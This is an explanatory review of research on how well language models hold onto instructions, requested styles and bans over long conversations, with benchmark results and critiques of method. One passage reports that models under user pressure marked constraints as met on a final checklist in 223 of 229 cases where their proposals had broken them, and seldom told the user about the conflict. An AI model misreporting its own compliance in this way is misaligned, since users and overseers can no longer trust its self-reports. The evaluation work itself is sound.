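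Han graded the memory task with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share. GPT-4o averaged 0.821, and 61 per cent of its answers scored a perfect 1. But its scores fell on five of the nine tasks as the conversations grew longer. The GPT models were better at repeating instructions than at keeping secrets.

GPT-4o could reproduce the instructions nearly word for word, so it had not lost them. Han concludes that the models' difficulty was in keeping track of the instructions and following them. To see why, Han plotted Llama 3.2's attention in two conversations it got wrong, and in both, most of the attention was on the latest instruction. This fits the conclusion, but it is weak evidence because there are only two failures and no successes to compare them with.

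Han compared average scores for memory and instruction-following from separate tasks, so GPT-4o may have broken instructions mostly in the conversations where it would also have failed to repeat them. BLEU is also a rough measure of recall. A model that leaves the word "never" out of a long instruction loses few points, even though this reverses the meaning, while an accurate paraphrase can lose many.

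*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) closes the first gap by testing, in the same conversation, whether models remember constraints and whether they follow them. Each of seven models received a research brief with five to eight firm constraints and wrote a proposal. Over the following turns, the user pressed for changes such as more novelty or one more component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model to restate the brief in the copy, so the answer never entered the original conversation.

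The models restated the brief with 97.3 per cent accuracy. But Claude Opus 4.6 judged that between 7.9 per cent (for GPT-5.4) and 93.4 per cent (for Llama 3.3 70B) of the final proposals broke at least one constraint that the model writing the proposal had just restated correctly. No conversation filled more than 6.3 per cent of the context window, so the brief can't have dropped out of it.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. Every model's rate was higher when GPT-5.4 was the judge, and GPT-5.4's own rate was 42.1 per cent. Most of the departures that Opus found were mild, stretching a constraint without plainly breaking it. Human raters who didn't know which model had written each proposal found outright violations in 7.7 per cent of those written in a single reply and 36.6 per cent of those written under pressure. The effect is real, but smaller than the highest figures suggest.

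Some of these departures may not be mistakes. A user who keeps asking for more components might be willing to relax a limit, and a model could reasonably give the latest message more weight. But the models rarely raised the conflict with the user. They had to end with a checklist of the constraints, and when it included a constraint the proposal had departed from, they marked that constraint as met in 223 of 229 cases.

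Even if a model can recall an instruction when asked in the same conversation, that doesn't show it used the instruction while writing. Asking "What did I ask you to avoid?" reminds the model of the instruction, but a question about Venice doesn't. Mittal compares this to what psychologists call prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right moment. For example, someone may know they need milk and still walk past the shop.

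Rules that apply only at the end of a reply depend most on this kind of memory. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3.1 followed a rule to end with a set phrase 50 percentage points less often. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

If models fail because nothing reminds them of the instruction at the right moment, a reminder should help. To test this, Kruthof had the models go over the brief again in the conversation itself, after turns 2 and 4. The share of proposals that departed from a constraint fell from 55 to 36 per cent for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93 to 92 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The user kept pressing for changes after each review, so this is a harder test than restating a request next to the question. Even so, a reminder seems to solve part of the problem for some models and almost none of it for others.

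### MultiChallenge and MT-Eval

Neither of the two best-known tests of lasting instructions includes a recall check, but each gives some evidence about causes.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., 2025) contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, and 69 of them test whether a model keeps following an instruction from the first message. In these, the user says the instruction applies to the whole conversation and never contradicts it later. In one, the organiser of a children's film festival asks the assistant never to recommend films with a UK rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films. The model under test writes only the last reply.

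For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question that a judge could answer from the assistant's reply alone. Using these questions, the judge agreed with human raters 92 per cent of the time on the instruction items, compared with 44 per cent when it received the whole conversation and general criteria.

In 2024, human raters judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the instruction in 59 per cent of the items, o1-preview in 34 per cent and GPT-4o in 14 per cent. These scores are low partly because the researchers tested six leading models, including these three, and kept only the conversations that at least three of the six failed.

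Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found no trend in scores as the number of turns increased, and suggested that the difficulty comes from the reasoning, not the length. This is plausible, since an average conversation has only about 1,200 words. But the way they built the conversations could have produced the same result. A program playing the user kept talking until the assistant made a mistake, so short and long conversations alike ended where a model had failed, although human editors revised them afterwards.

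Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that models have improved most in two categories, keeping to instructions and remembering facts about the user. In April 2026, Muse Spark led Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard with 75.5 per cent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 71.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro with 69.2. These scores are averages over all four categories of the test, including the other two, editing and consistency. The best average in the original paper was 41.4 per cent, but the scores aren't strictly comparable because Scale has since changed the judge and revised 54 items.

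An older test in *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) counts the turns in which a model follows an opening instruction. The user gives one of 14 instructions, such as replying in capital letters, and then asks unrelated questions for the rest of a ten-turn conversation. Code checks every reply. A second version puts the instruction and each question in a single message, which both removes the intervening turns and restates the instruction. A third version replaces the model's earlier replies with correct ones.

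| Model | Single message | Ten turns | Ten turns, correct earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.5 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 6.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 7.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.9 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

*Replies that obeyed the instruction, out of ten.*

These models are all outdated, but the comparison is still a good example of how to separate causes. Mixtral failed about three times in ten even when the instruction was in the same message, so forgetting didn't cause those failures. It failed about four more times in ten when the instruction came earlier in the conversation, but these extra failures disappeared when the earlier replies were correct. The instruction was equally far back in both versions, so distance alone can't explain the extra failures. Mixtral may have been copying its own mistakes, as Huang and colleagues found with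 GPT-5.2. But the correct replies also served as examples of the rule, which may account for part of the improvement.

Distance did matter in another of their tasks, where models had to revise or answer questions about a document. Kwan and colleagues inserted six unrelated turns either before the document or between the document and the questions. As in RealPref, this separates the effect of distance from that of length. Qwen 14B scored 6.3 with no unrelated turns, 6.2 with them before the document and 5.2 with them after it. GPT-4 scored about the same in all three conditions.

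### Sudden loss, gradual decay and failure from the start

Counting the turns where a model followed an instruction doesn't show when it failed. A model that scores five out of ten may have followed the instruction for five turns and then stopped, or followed it every other turn. A model can also break an instruction and later follow it again. In the example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* where every reply must begin with the letter r, the improved system also broke the rule at turn 4 but followed it again at turn 10. To see the pattern, researchers have to test at several points and plot the results.

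Some models score low from the first test turn. In MT-Eval, Vicuna 13B didn't write a single reply in lower case in either of the two conversations that required it. In Kruthof's small trial with coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite departed from a constraint in 19 of 20 runs where it wrote only one reply, and in 16 of 20 runs after several turns of pressure. The second result alone would look like the model losing track of its instructions, but a better memory wouldn't help a model that already departs from them in its first reply.

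Models gradually become less reliable at following a single instruction over a long conversation. Canaverde and colleagues gave 11 models one constraint at the start of 50-turn conversations and checked every reply. Average accuracy fell by 26 per cent between the first turn and the last, without a sharp drop at any point.

Average compliance can decline smoothly even when compliance in each conversation stops abruptly. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance at every turn of dropping the request for good. Each conversation then goes from full compliance to none in one step, but the share still complying after *t* turns is 0.98 to the power *t*, which is 82 per cent after 10 turns and 45 per cent after 40. Gradual and sudden decay can be told apart only by looking at individual conversations.

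When many conversations stop following a request at the same turn, researchers can usually find the cause in that turn. In Kruthof's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite departed from the brief in 42 per cent of runs at turn 1, 79 per cent at turn 2 and 87 per cent at turn 5. Most of the increase came when the user first pushed for changes, and there was no such jump when the user just wrote "Continue."

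Canaverde and colleagues saw accuracy drop whenever the user added another constraint. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a reply passed only if it met every constraint in force. A model that meets each of three constraints 80 per cent of the time, independently, will meet all three only 51 per cent of the time. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why models also did worse when three constraints arrived one by one than when all three arrived together.

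When the user replaced the old constraint with a new one, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So the models could still follow a recent instruction after 40 turns. Accuracy then tended to fall faster than it had after the first turn. If restating a request has the same effect as giving a new one, the user with the Venice question could get suggestions for a quiet weekend by mentioning crowds again at turn 40, but might have to repeat the request sooner the next time.

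## Measuring whether a requested style lasts

A style instruction such as the 80-word limit applies to nearly every reply, so researchers can check whether the assistant follows it throughout a conversation instead of planting a test question at the end.

A reply can also miss a requested style by a little or a lot. If the replies run to 78 words at turn 3, 85 at turn 12 and 150 at turn 40, a pass-or-fail check records one pass and two failures, although the reply at turn 40 is nearly twice as long as the one at turn 12.

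When a model stops following a style instruction, it goes back to its default style, which may be close to what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a friendly assistant will probably still have one at turn 40, even if the request stopped having any effect at turn 5, while someone who asks for a cold assistant will notice the change. So researchers need to compare a late reply both with the early ones and with what the model would have written at that point if nobody had asked for a style.

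### What code can count

Length, bullet points and language are easy to check with code. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, label each reply with any violations it contains, such as "too long" or "no bullets". For a violation *v*, the rate is

violation rate(*v*) = test replies that contain *v* ÷ all test replies

The researchers used it on six invented users who each wanted a particular combination of response length, bullet points and language (English or Chinese). The users stated these preferences in one session. In the next, they set simple tasks, such as listing three healthy breakfast ideas, without repeating them. The researchers compared a model that had no memory of the first session with one that received stored notes about the user.

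| Version of the test | Memory | Too long | Bullets missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no complaints from users | No | 42% | 50% |
| Short, no complaints from users | Yes | 17% | 0% |
| Ten sessions, complaints allowed | No | 17% | 29% |
| Ten sessions, complaints allowed | Yes | 8% | 0% |

The model without memory had no record of the requests, so its figures in the short version are base rates. It wrote replies that were too long for the user 42 per cent of the time, and the notes cut that by 25 percentage points. The samples are small. Every rate in the short version is a whole number of twelfths, so the results may rest on as few as a dozen replies.

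The denominator is also too broad, because the formula as printed divides by all test replies, including those to users who never asked for bullet points. Those replies can't be missing requested bullets, so counting them makes the rate lower than it is for the users who asked.

Hao and colleagues' main experiment was much harder, with 60 invented users who each had about 43 style preferences. Many were conditional, such as answering in three sentences or fewer when the user says "quick question". The assistant, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, completed 55.2 per cent of the tasks with the memory system and 54.3 per cent without it. The simulated users also wrote 17 per cent less with the memory system, but they had to insist on a preference about as often per turn as with a simpler system that stored written summaries. Hao and colleagues report that the small model often treated the stored rules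 as background data instead of following them.

A judge has to score warmth, sarcasm and formality, because word counts can mislead. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) lists contractions, an inclusive "we", reassurance, and acknowledging the user's feelings among its guidelines for making a reply warmer. Code could count the contractions and the uses of "we", but it would also count the "we" in "we regret to inform you", which isn't warm.

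One way round this is to test only styles that judges can agree on. Canaverde and colleagues kept the instruction "All responses must be snarky" but excluded requests such as "Write a creative response". This makes the scores more reliable but leaves out the styles that are hardest to judge. In their 50-turn conversations, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from March 2026, lost at most 12 per cent of its accuracy on a single instruction, less than half the average loss.

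### A cold assistant and a sarcastic one

The most detailed test of a style that needs judgement is by Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. They tested whether an assistant stays unemotional after a user asks it to be. They had DeepSeek-V3 write 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, divided equally between entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. They sent every script to three models under three conditions: no style instruction, an instruction to be cold, and an instruction to be sarcastic. This produced 90,000 replies.

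The cold instruction was to "act like a machine" and give useful advice without empathy. The sarcastic one was to be impatient and mocking while still giving sound advice. Both were in the system prompt, with three sample dialogues.

Because the scripts were fixed, the user sent the same message at turn 60 whatever the assistant had written at turn 59. This made the conditions easy to compare. It also meant the user never complained, as a real user might, when the cold assistant began to sound friendly.

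DeepSeek-V3 then graded each reply from 1 to 7 on five qualities: harm, the negative emotion it would provoke, inappropriateness, empathic language and human-likeness. Both instructions worked at first. In the first 33 turns, the cold replies scored 2.6 to 3.2 points lower than the default replies on empathic language, and the sarcastic replies scored 3.4 to 4.6 points higher on inappropriateness.

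To track what happened next, Reani and colleagues measured the distance between the styled reply and the same model's default reply to the same message at the same turn:

*D* = |*Y*(style) − *Y*(default)|

Here *Y* is the judge's score. Suppose the user describes a bad day at turn 20, and the judge gives the default reply 6 for empathic language and the cold reply 2.5, a distance of 3.5. If the scores at turn 90 are 5.5 and 3, the distance has shrunk by one point, to 2.5. Half of that drop comes from the cold replies getting warmer and half from the default replies getting cooler.

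The researchers averaged the distance across empathic language and human-likeness for the cold style, and across the other three qualities for the sarcastic style. They fitted a straight line to the distance over the conversation and multiplied its slope by 99 to get the change between turns 1 and 100.

| Style | Model | Average distance, early | Average distance, late | Fitted change over 100 turns |
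|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | −1.15 |
| Cold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | −0.69 |
| Cold | GPT-4o mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | −0.73 |
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | −2.47 |
| Sarcastic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | −0.23 |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | −2.56 |

The cold style weakened in all three models, but 72 to 85 per cent of the early distance remained late in the conversation. Gemini kept nearly all of its sarcasm, while DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini lost about 60 per cent of theirs.

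Reani and colleagues call the loss of coldness "affective default lock-in", meaning that users can't reliably opt out of a warm manner, but "lock-in" seems too strong because the cold style mostly lasted. Some of the lost distance also came from changes in the default replies. Averaged over the two qualities, the cold replies' scores rose by 0.82 points for DeepSeek, 0.40 for Gemini and 0.52 for GPT-4o mini, less than the distance fell. If the cold replies stayed below the default throughout, the default replies must have become less warm or less human-like, which accounts for about 29 per cent of the lost distance for DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini and 42 per cent for Gemini. With sarcasm, nearly all the change in DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini was in the sarcastic replies.

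### The default moves too

A model's default style at turn 1 is a poor guide to its default at turn 100. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found large shifts after long programming sessions. They copied real sessions at several points and asked an unrelated question in each copy, such as which programming language the model liked best. In a fresh chat, a model would typically reply that it had no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless text of the same length.

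On a scale from 0 to 3, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 points further from the usual assistant manner after real sessions than after the meaningless text in September 2026. GPT-6 hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. The size of these shifts depends on the judge, and five judges who graded the same kind of replies disagreed even about the direction of the average shift.

Ding and colleagues also used a check that needs no judge, in which they asked the model for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Four Anthropic models broke this format more often after a real session. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote far longer replies than after the meaningless text, so checking format alone would have missed the change.

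The topic of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three open models and found that they moved away from their usual assistant character most often in long conversations about therapy and philosophy, and stayed close to it in conversations about coding. This is a good reason to compare replies at the same turn of the same script, as Reani and colleagues do.

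### Did the style fade faster when the stakes were higher?

Reani and colleagues conclude that both styles faded faster in finance, medicine and mental health than in entertainment. Their breakdown by subject supports this for sarcasm, but only partly for coldness:

| Style | Entertainment | Finance | Medicine | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | −0.60 | −0.61 | −0.92 | −1.29 |
| Sarcastic | −1.02 | −2.45 | −1.96 | −1.61 |

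*Change in distance from the default over 100 turns, all models together.*

The cold style faded no faster in finance than in entertainment, even though money is a serious subject. People who ask about money may show less distress than people who ask about their health, so the emotion in the user's messages could matter more than the stakes. The default style is probably also warmest in conversations about mental health, so the cold style would have started further from it there and had more room to fade.

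The paper's main text gives smaller changes for the same comparison, −0.29 for the cold style in entertainment and −0.62 in the other three subjects together. The table's figures, from an appendix, are probably more reliable because they average out to the overall results for the three models.

### Could the method have caused the drift?

Reani and colleagues used a sliding window for long conversations, so the model received only the most recent part. They don't give the window's size or make clear whether the style instruction stayed in place when older turns dropped out. If it dropped out too, the model had only its own earlier replies to keep its style cold, and a gradual return to the default would be unsurprising.

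The window may not have cut any of the conversation. If the turns were as long as those in Zhao and colleagues' conversations, 100 of them would come to about 34,000 tokens, which all three models could read in full. Gemini also stayed sarcastic to the end with the same software, which makes it less likely that the instruction was lost completely, although Gemini could have been copying its own sarcastic replies. Rerunning a few scripts with the whole conversation and the instruction in place would settle the question.

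A more serious concern is that the judge graded human-likeness poorly, and human-likeness makes up half of the cold style's score. The judge's scores correlated at only 0.54 with the average of five human raters and were off by 2 points on average, more than any change in the cold style. The human raters also agreed less with one another about human-likeness than about the other qualities. For empathic language, the judge's correlation with the human raters was 0.97 and its average error was 0.4 points. The rise in empathic language alone, between 0.48 and 0.82 points, is therefore better evidence of drift than the combined distance.

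The examples given to the judge could also have skewed its scores. With each reply, the judge received three examples graded by people. Software chose them to match the reply's style, subject and whether the turn was early, middle or late, so the examples changed during the conversation. If the late examples of the cold style were warmer than the earlier ones, the judge might have graded late replies as warmer too. A sudden change in the scores around turns 34 and 67, where the examples would have changed, would suggest this.

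GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so the results don't describe the leading assistants of late 2026. But newer models can also lose a requested manner. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD symptoms talking to a friend. Over 14 replies with no reminder, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of a possible 54, a steep drop for such a short conversation. However, this is role-play and not a style many users would request, and a student may have less to report as the conversation goes on.

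### Spoken assistants that sound sad for one reply

In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) tested whether spoken assistants keep a requested speaking style, which can fade within four replies. They asked five assistants to keep to one of ten styles: a happy, sad, angry or neutral tone, a North American or Indian accent, a loud or quiet voice, or fast or slow speech. Each assistant had 100 conversations per style with a simulated user.

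Software measured each reply's volume and speed directly and compared them with those of the same assistant reading the same words normally. Trained classifiers identified tone and accent. The accent classifier agreed well with human listeners, but the tone classifier agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.51.

Lin and colleagues report how often the assistant had the right style in its first reply, and how far this rate dropped afterwards on average:

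average drop = the mean of max(first rate − later rate, 0) over the later replies

For GPT-4o mini's sad voice, the later rates were 53, 67 and 76 points below the first, an average drop of 65.3.

| Assistant | Requested tone | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Sad | 85% | 32% | 18% | 9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | Sad | 78% | 65% | 44% | 45% | 26.7 |
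| Gemini Live | Sad | 72% | 54% | 47% | 51% | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Happy | 89% | 90% | 87% | 84% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Angry | 5% | 1% | 0% | 3% | 3.7 |

The last two rows show why the average drop alone isn't enough to judge whether a style lasts. Qwen2.5-Omni's drop for anger was small because it hardly sounded angry to begin with. GPT-4o mini kept sounding happy when asked to, but it also sounded happy in 69 per cent of replies when the user had asked only for a particular speed or volume. Much of its apparent success with happiness would therefore have occurred without the request.

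Most of the assistants hadn't forgotten the instruction. GPT-4o mini could repeat the request for a sad voice every time. Having to repeat the request before each new reply cut the average drop from 65.3 to 30.3 points, so the question also served as a reminder. Step-Audio 2 mini, a small open model, recalled its instructions only 55 to 70 per cent of the time by the fourth reply, so forgetting may explain some of its failures. In 2026, Zhu and Yuan tested constraints that included written format and persona instructions, and found that models could still recall the constraint in 88.6 per cent of failures. One of their seven models kept every constraint, so fading isn't inevitable.

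Lin and colleagues also changed the requested style mid-conversation. The user asked for an angry voice first and a sad one in the second message. GPT-4o sounded sad in 82 per cent of its second replies, but in only 55 per cent of its third and 40 per cent of its fourth. Gemini Live stayed between 61 and 66 per cent. Both assistants also switched from a North American to an Indian accent almost every time and mostly kept it.

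By the fourth reply, the North American accent had returned in 9 per cent of Gemini Live's conversations and 7 per cent of GPT-4o's. This could mean that the old instruction still had some effect, or that the assistants were returning to their default, which is also North American. Testing a switch between two non-default accents would have distinguished these explanations.

These results come from spoken assistants of 2024 and 2025, and may not apply to newer assistants or to written style. However, when the voice stopped sounding sad or angry, the words often did too. Most of the assistants also followed a style instruction less well when it came in the system prompt than in the user's message. For GPT-4o mini's sad voice, the difference was about 50 percentage points in the first reply. This bears on the study of cold and sarcastic replies, because Reani and colleagues treat a system prompt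 as the most control a user could have.

### Trained warmth or a diluted instruction?

Companies train assistants to be polite and supportive, and this training may be why an assistant asked to be cold becomes warmer as the conversation goes on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) sets out a related view, that a model's character settles into the mode that training reinforced most. The rival explanation is that later text weakens the instruction until the assistant returns to its default manner.

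Lin and colleagues' measurements are consistent with dilution. In Step-Audio 2 mini, the share of attention on an instruction to speak slowly fell from 8.6 per cent in the first reply to 0.6 per cent in the fourth. But attention to any early sentence tends to fall as text accumulates, so the measurements don't show that this drop caused the change in style. *DIAL* also uses dilution to explain why an instruction's effect fades when the user gives it only once. It reports that training on long texts reduces the drift, which suggests that length alone doesn't determine the amount of dilution.

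Over the same scripts, however, GPT-4o mini kept 81 per cent of its early distance from the default with Reani and colleagues' cold style and 39 per cent with their sarcastic one. Dilution that depended only on conversation length would have affected both styles about equally. Training explains the difference more easily, if it discourages mockery more strongly than coldness. In a separate trial, the researchers asked each model 100 times to play an openly harmful character. GPT-4o mini refused every time, and DeepSeek's service blocked every attempt or returned an error. Gemini, the model whose sarcasm lasted, always complied. This is only a hint, because the trial covered just three models. The cold instruction also asked for lists of actions, and earlier lists in the conversation may have helped to sustain that style.

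The role-playing students give mixed evidence about dilution. Restating the whole description of the student slowed the decline by 35 to 38 per cent, while a message about the particular behaviours that had faded slowed it by 87 per cent. If dilution were the only cause, putting the full description next to the reply should have fully restored the student's behaviour. However, the test was somewhat unfair to restating, because each restatement applied to only one of the two replies that the judges graded together.

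The two explanations make different predictions in tests that nobody has to leave to argument:

| Change to the test | If training pulls towards warmth | If later text dilutes the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a style warmer than the default | It lasts longer than a cold style | It fades about as fast as a cold style |
| Restate the instruction before a late reply | The reply is still warmer than at turn 1 | The reply is as cold as at turn 1 |
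| Replace the conversation with neutral text of equal length | Little drift | About the same drift |
| Give a copy of the model extra training in warmth | Faster drift | The same drift |

The warm and cold styles would have to start equally far from the default, or the one that started farther away would seem to fade faster. Researchers would also need to replace the assistant's earlier replies with ones in the right style. Otherwise a model might stay warm after a restatement because it was copying its own recent warmth, as GPT-5.2 copied earlier replies in Huang and colleagues' conversations. Using neutral text also complicates the comparison because it removes the user's emotional messages, and a model may pick up the user's writing style without any pull from training.

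The most direct test of the dilution explanation would compare two copies of a model, one with extra training in warmth, when both are given the same text. If both started equally cold and the one with extra training became warmer faster, dilution alone could not explain the difference.

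## Measuring whether prohibitions hold

Prohibitions are awkward to test because compliance means that something is absent. If a user bans bullet points and the assistant writes a plan for Venice without them, it might have done so anyway. A single bullet point at turn 40 breaks the ban, even if every other reply complied. The ban also puts the words "bullet points" into the context window, which might make a list more likely. Psychologists describe a similar effect in people, who often think of a white bear when told not to.

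### Bans that cost nothing to obey

Suppose a user bans the word "very". In *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), replies satisfied single-word bans 94 to 95 per cent of the time when no ban had been given, so a model that ignored such a ban would still score about 94 per cent. Testers therefore need a second run without the ban to find how often the word appears anyway. If it appears in only 6 per cent of those replies, even perfect obedience can't show an effect of more than 6 percentage points.

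Another solution is to test only bans that a model is unlikely to obey by accident. Canaverde and colleagues do this by filtering out easy constraints and keeping ones like "Don't use any pronouns." This makes scores easier to interpret, but it excludes bans on anything the model does only occasionally, and those may be common in real use.

Deleting the ban for the second run also shortens the text and moves everything after the ban. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) avoids this by replacing the instruction with neutral text of the same length. In a small comparison, the two methods agreed on only six of ten instructions, no better than chance, so the choice of method may matter.

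Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, added a run with an unrelated ban, such as "Do not mention flowers", to check whether any prohibition would change the replies. Llama 3.1 8B named the target concept in 10.0 per cent of replies with no ban, 12.3 per cent with the unrelated ban and none with a ban on the concept itself. The drop therefore came from the content of the ban. The zero may understate how often the model broke the ban, because the researchers excluded replies that named a banned concept from their analyses of the ban.

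### Semantic pressure

A word's probability without the ban also helps predict how often the ban will fail. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, calls this probability semantic pressure. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The model had to answer in one word. A second version of each prompt also banned the natural answer, in this case "Paris". Rana sampled 16 answers to each banned version, 40,000 in all.

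The semantic pressure of a word, *P*₀, is the probability that the model answers with it when there is no ban:

*P*₀ = the sum, over all spellings of the word, of *P*(spelling) × *P*(the word ends there)

The spellings differ in capital letters and in whether a space comes first. The second factor keeps "Parisian" from counting as "Paris".

Rana then fitted a curve to the answers given under the ban:

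chance of breaking the ban = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × *P*₀), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For a word the model would never have used, the curve gives a 5 per cent chance of a violation. This rises to 17 per cent at a pressure of 0.5 and 45 per cent at a pressure of 1. The measured rates were close to this:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
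|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

The curve accounts for 93 per cent of the variation between the five group averages, but it predicts single cases poorly because two prompts with the same pressure can have very different violation rates.

The runs with and without the ban differed much more at high pressure than at low pressure. Averaged over all 903 prompts in the top group, the ban lowered the word's probability by about 0.56. In the bottom group it made almost no difference on average, because the word was already unlikely. The table alone could give nearly the opposite impression, that the ban worked well at low pressure and badly at high pressure.

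### Why the ban failed

Rana also recorded the model's most likely answer to each prompt with a ban, and counted the 624 prompts where that answer contained the forbidden word as failures. At high pressure, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in the successes but by 0.19 in the failures. At low pressure, it raised the probability by 0.41 in the failures.

Part of this gap is built into the definition, since a prompt counts as a failure when the word stays likely. To find where the two groups diverge, Rana estimated what the model would have answered at each of its 28 layers, the successive steps of its computation. The groups diverge only in the last six. In those layers, attention makes the forbidden word less likely, while the feed-forward networks, the other main component of each layer, make it more likely. In failures, the feed-forward networks raised the word's likelihood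 more and attention lowered it less.

Rana then replaced the model's internal state in one late layer at a time with its state from the run without the ban. This raised the word's probability in successes by up to 0.38, so the late layers had been suppressing the word. In failures it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had made the word more likely.

Attention measurements don't support the simple explanation suggested by the white bear idea, that the model focuses on the word "Paris" and overlooks "do not". The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures, but it also did so in 93 per cent of successes, so this pattern can't explain why the ban fails. The first version of the paper had not made this comparison.

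A different sign of priming did survive the check. Naming the forbidden word raised its probability in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes. But there were three times as many successes, so these prompts still succeeded more often than they failed, by roughly 240 to 170. In another 40 per cent of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability but not enough, and in the remaining 33 per cent the probability hardly changed. Weak suppression is therefore a more common problem than priming, at least in this model.

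The task is also unusually hard because the forbidden word is the right answer and the model can respond with only one word. In a chat, it could replace "Paris" with "the city on the Seine".

### Does naming the word backfire in other models?

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Each text contained an introduction to a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain word, and up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The researchers measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next. In most models, this probability was higher soon after the ban than after the longest filler, especially when the filler was about the same topic. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect.

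This is weaker evidence of backfiring than it seems. Mentioning a word tends to make it more likely for a while, whether or not the sentence bans it. To isolate the effect of the ban, the main comparison would have to be with text that doesn't contain the ban. Mann and colleagues included such a condition, but their main results compare the word's probability with its level after the longest filler. They also measured only the probability of the next word, not what the models would write in a full reply.

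Varshney and Yadav made a cleaner comparison by giving Llama 3.1 8B either a list of the rules in force or the same list plus the rules the user had withdrawn, under a "do not follow" heading. Naming the withdrawn rules clearly did harm with this small model, whose replies followed them 38.0 per cent of the time, compared with 14.8 per cent when the list left them out.

Larger models may be less vulnerable. In Zhu's coding conversations, Qwen3-8B often kept following a rule after the user had withdrawn it, while the much larger Qwen3-Max never did in 600 attempts. But neither that study nor the others above measured semantic pressure in a leading assistant of late 2026. A tester could measure it without access to the model's internals by removing the ban, asking the same question many times, and counting how often the word appears.

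### Taboo and the cost of obeying

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using the related words on the card, and the others try to guess it. A player can obey the rules and still lose by giving a useless description, so the game shows how much obeying the rules worsens the descriptions.

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models describe the words on 194 Italian cards in up to 30 words each. The baseline prompt didn't mention the forbidden words. In another condition, the prompt listed them and banned words with the same root. In two others, software enforced the ban. One program blocked forbidden word stems before the model began, and the other checked each word as the model finished it and made the model choose again if the word was forbidden.

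| Model | No ban | Ban in the prompt | Blocked beforehand | Checked while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

*Descriptions that kept the rules of the game.*

Only between a quarter and a third of descriptions avoided the forbidden words when there was no ban, so the ban in the prompt had a large effect. Enforcement removed nearly all the forbidden words but led to another mistake. GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning gave away the answer itself in 17.5 per cent of its descriptions under enforcement, compared with 3.1 per cent when the ban was only in the prompt. Its instructions did not forbid this, although any player would know not to do it.

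Blocking word stems beforehand was also crude. When one card banned the phrase *per la miseria*, roughly "good grief", the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including the Italian words for "for" and "the".

GPT-OSS-20B's compliance with the prompted ban rose from 72.2 to 97.4 per cent when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning probably accounts for much of the increase, but the researchers also used a setting that discourages repetition in the reasoning runs only. Such settings often apply to words in the prompt, which included the forbidden words, so the setting may also have improved compliance.

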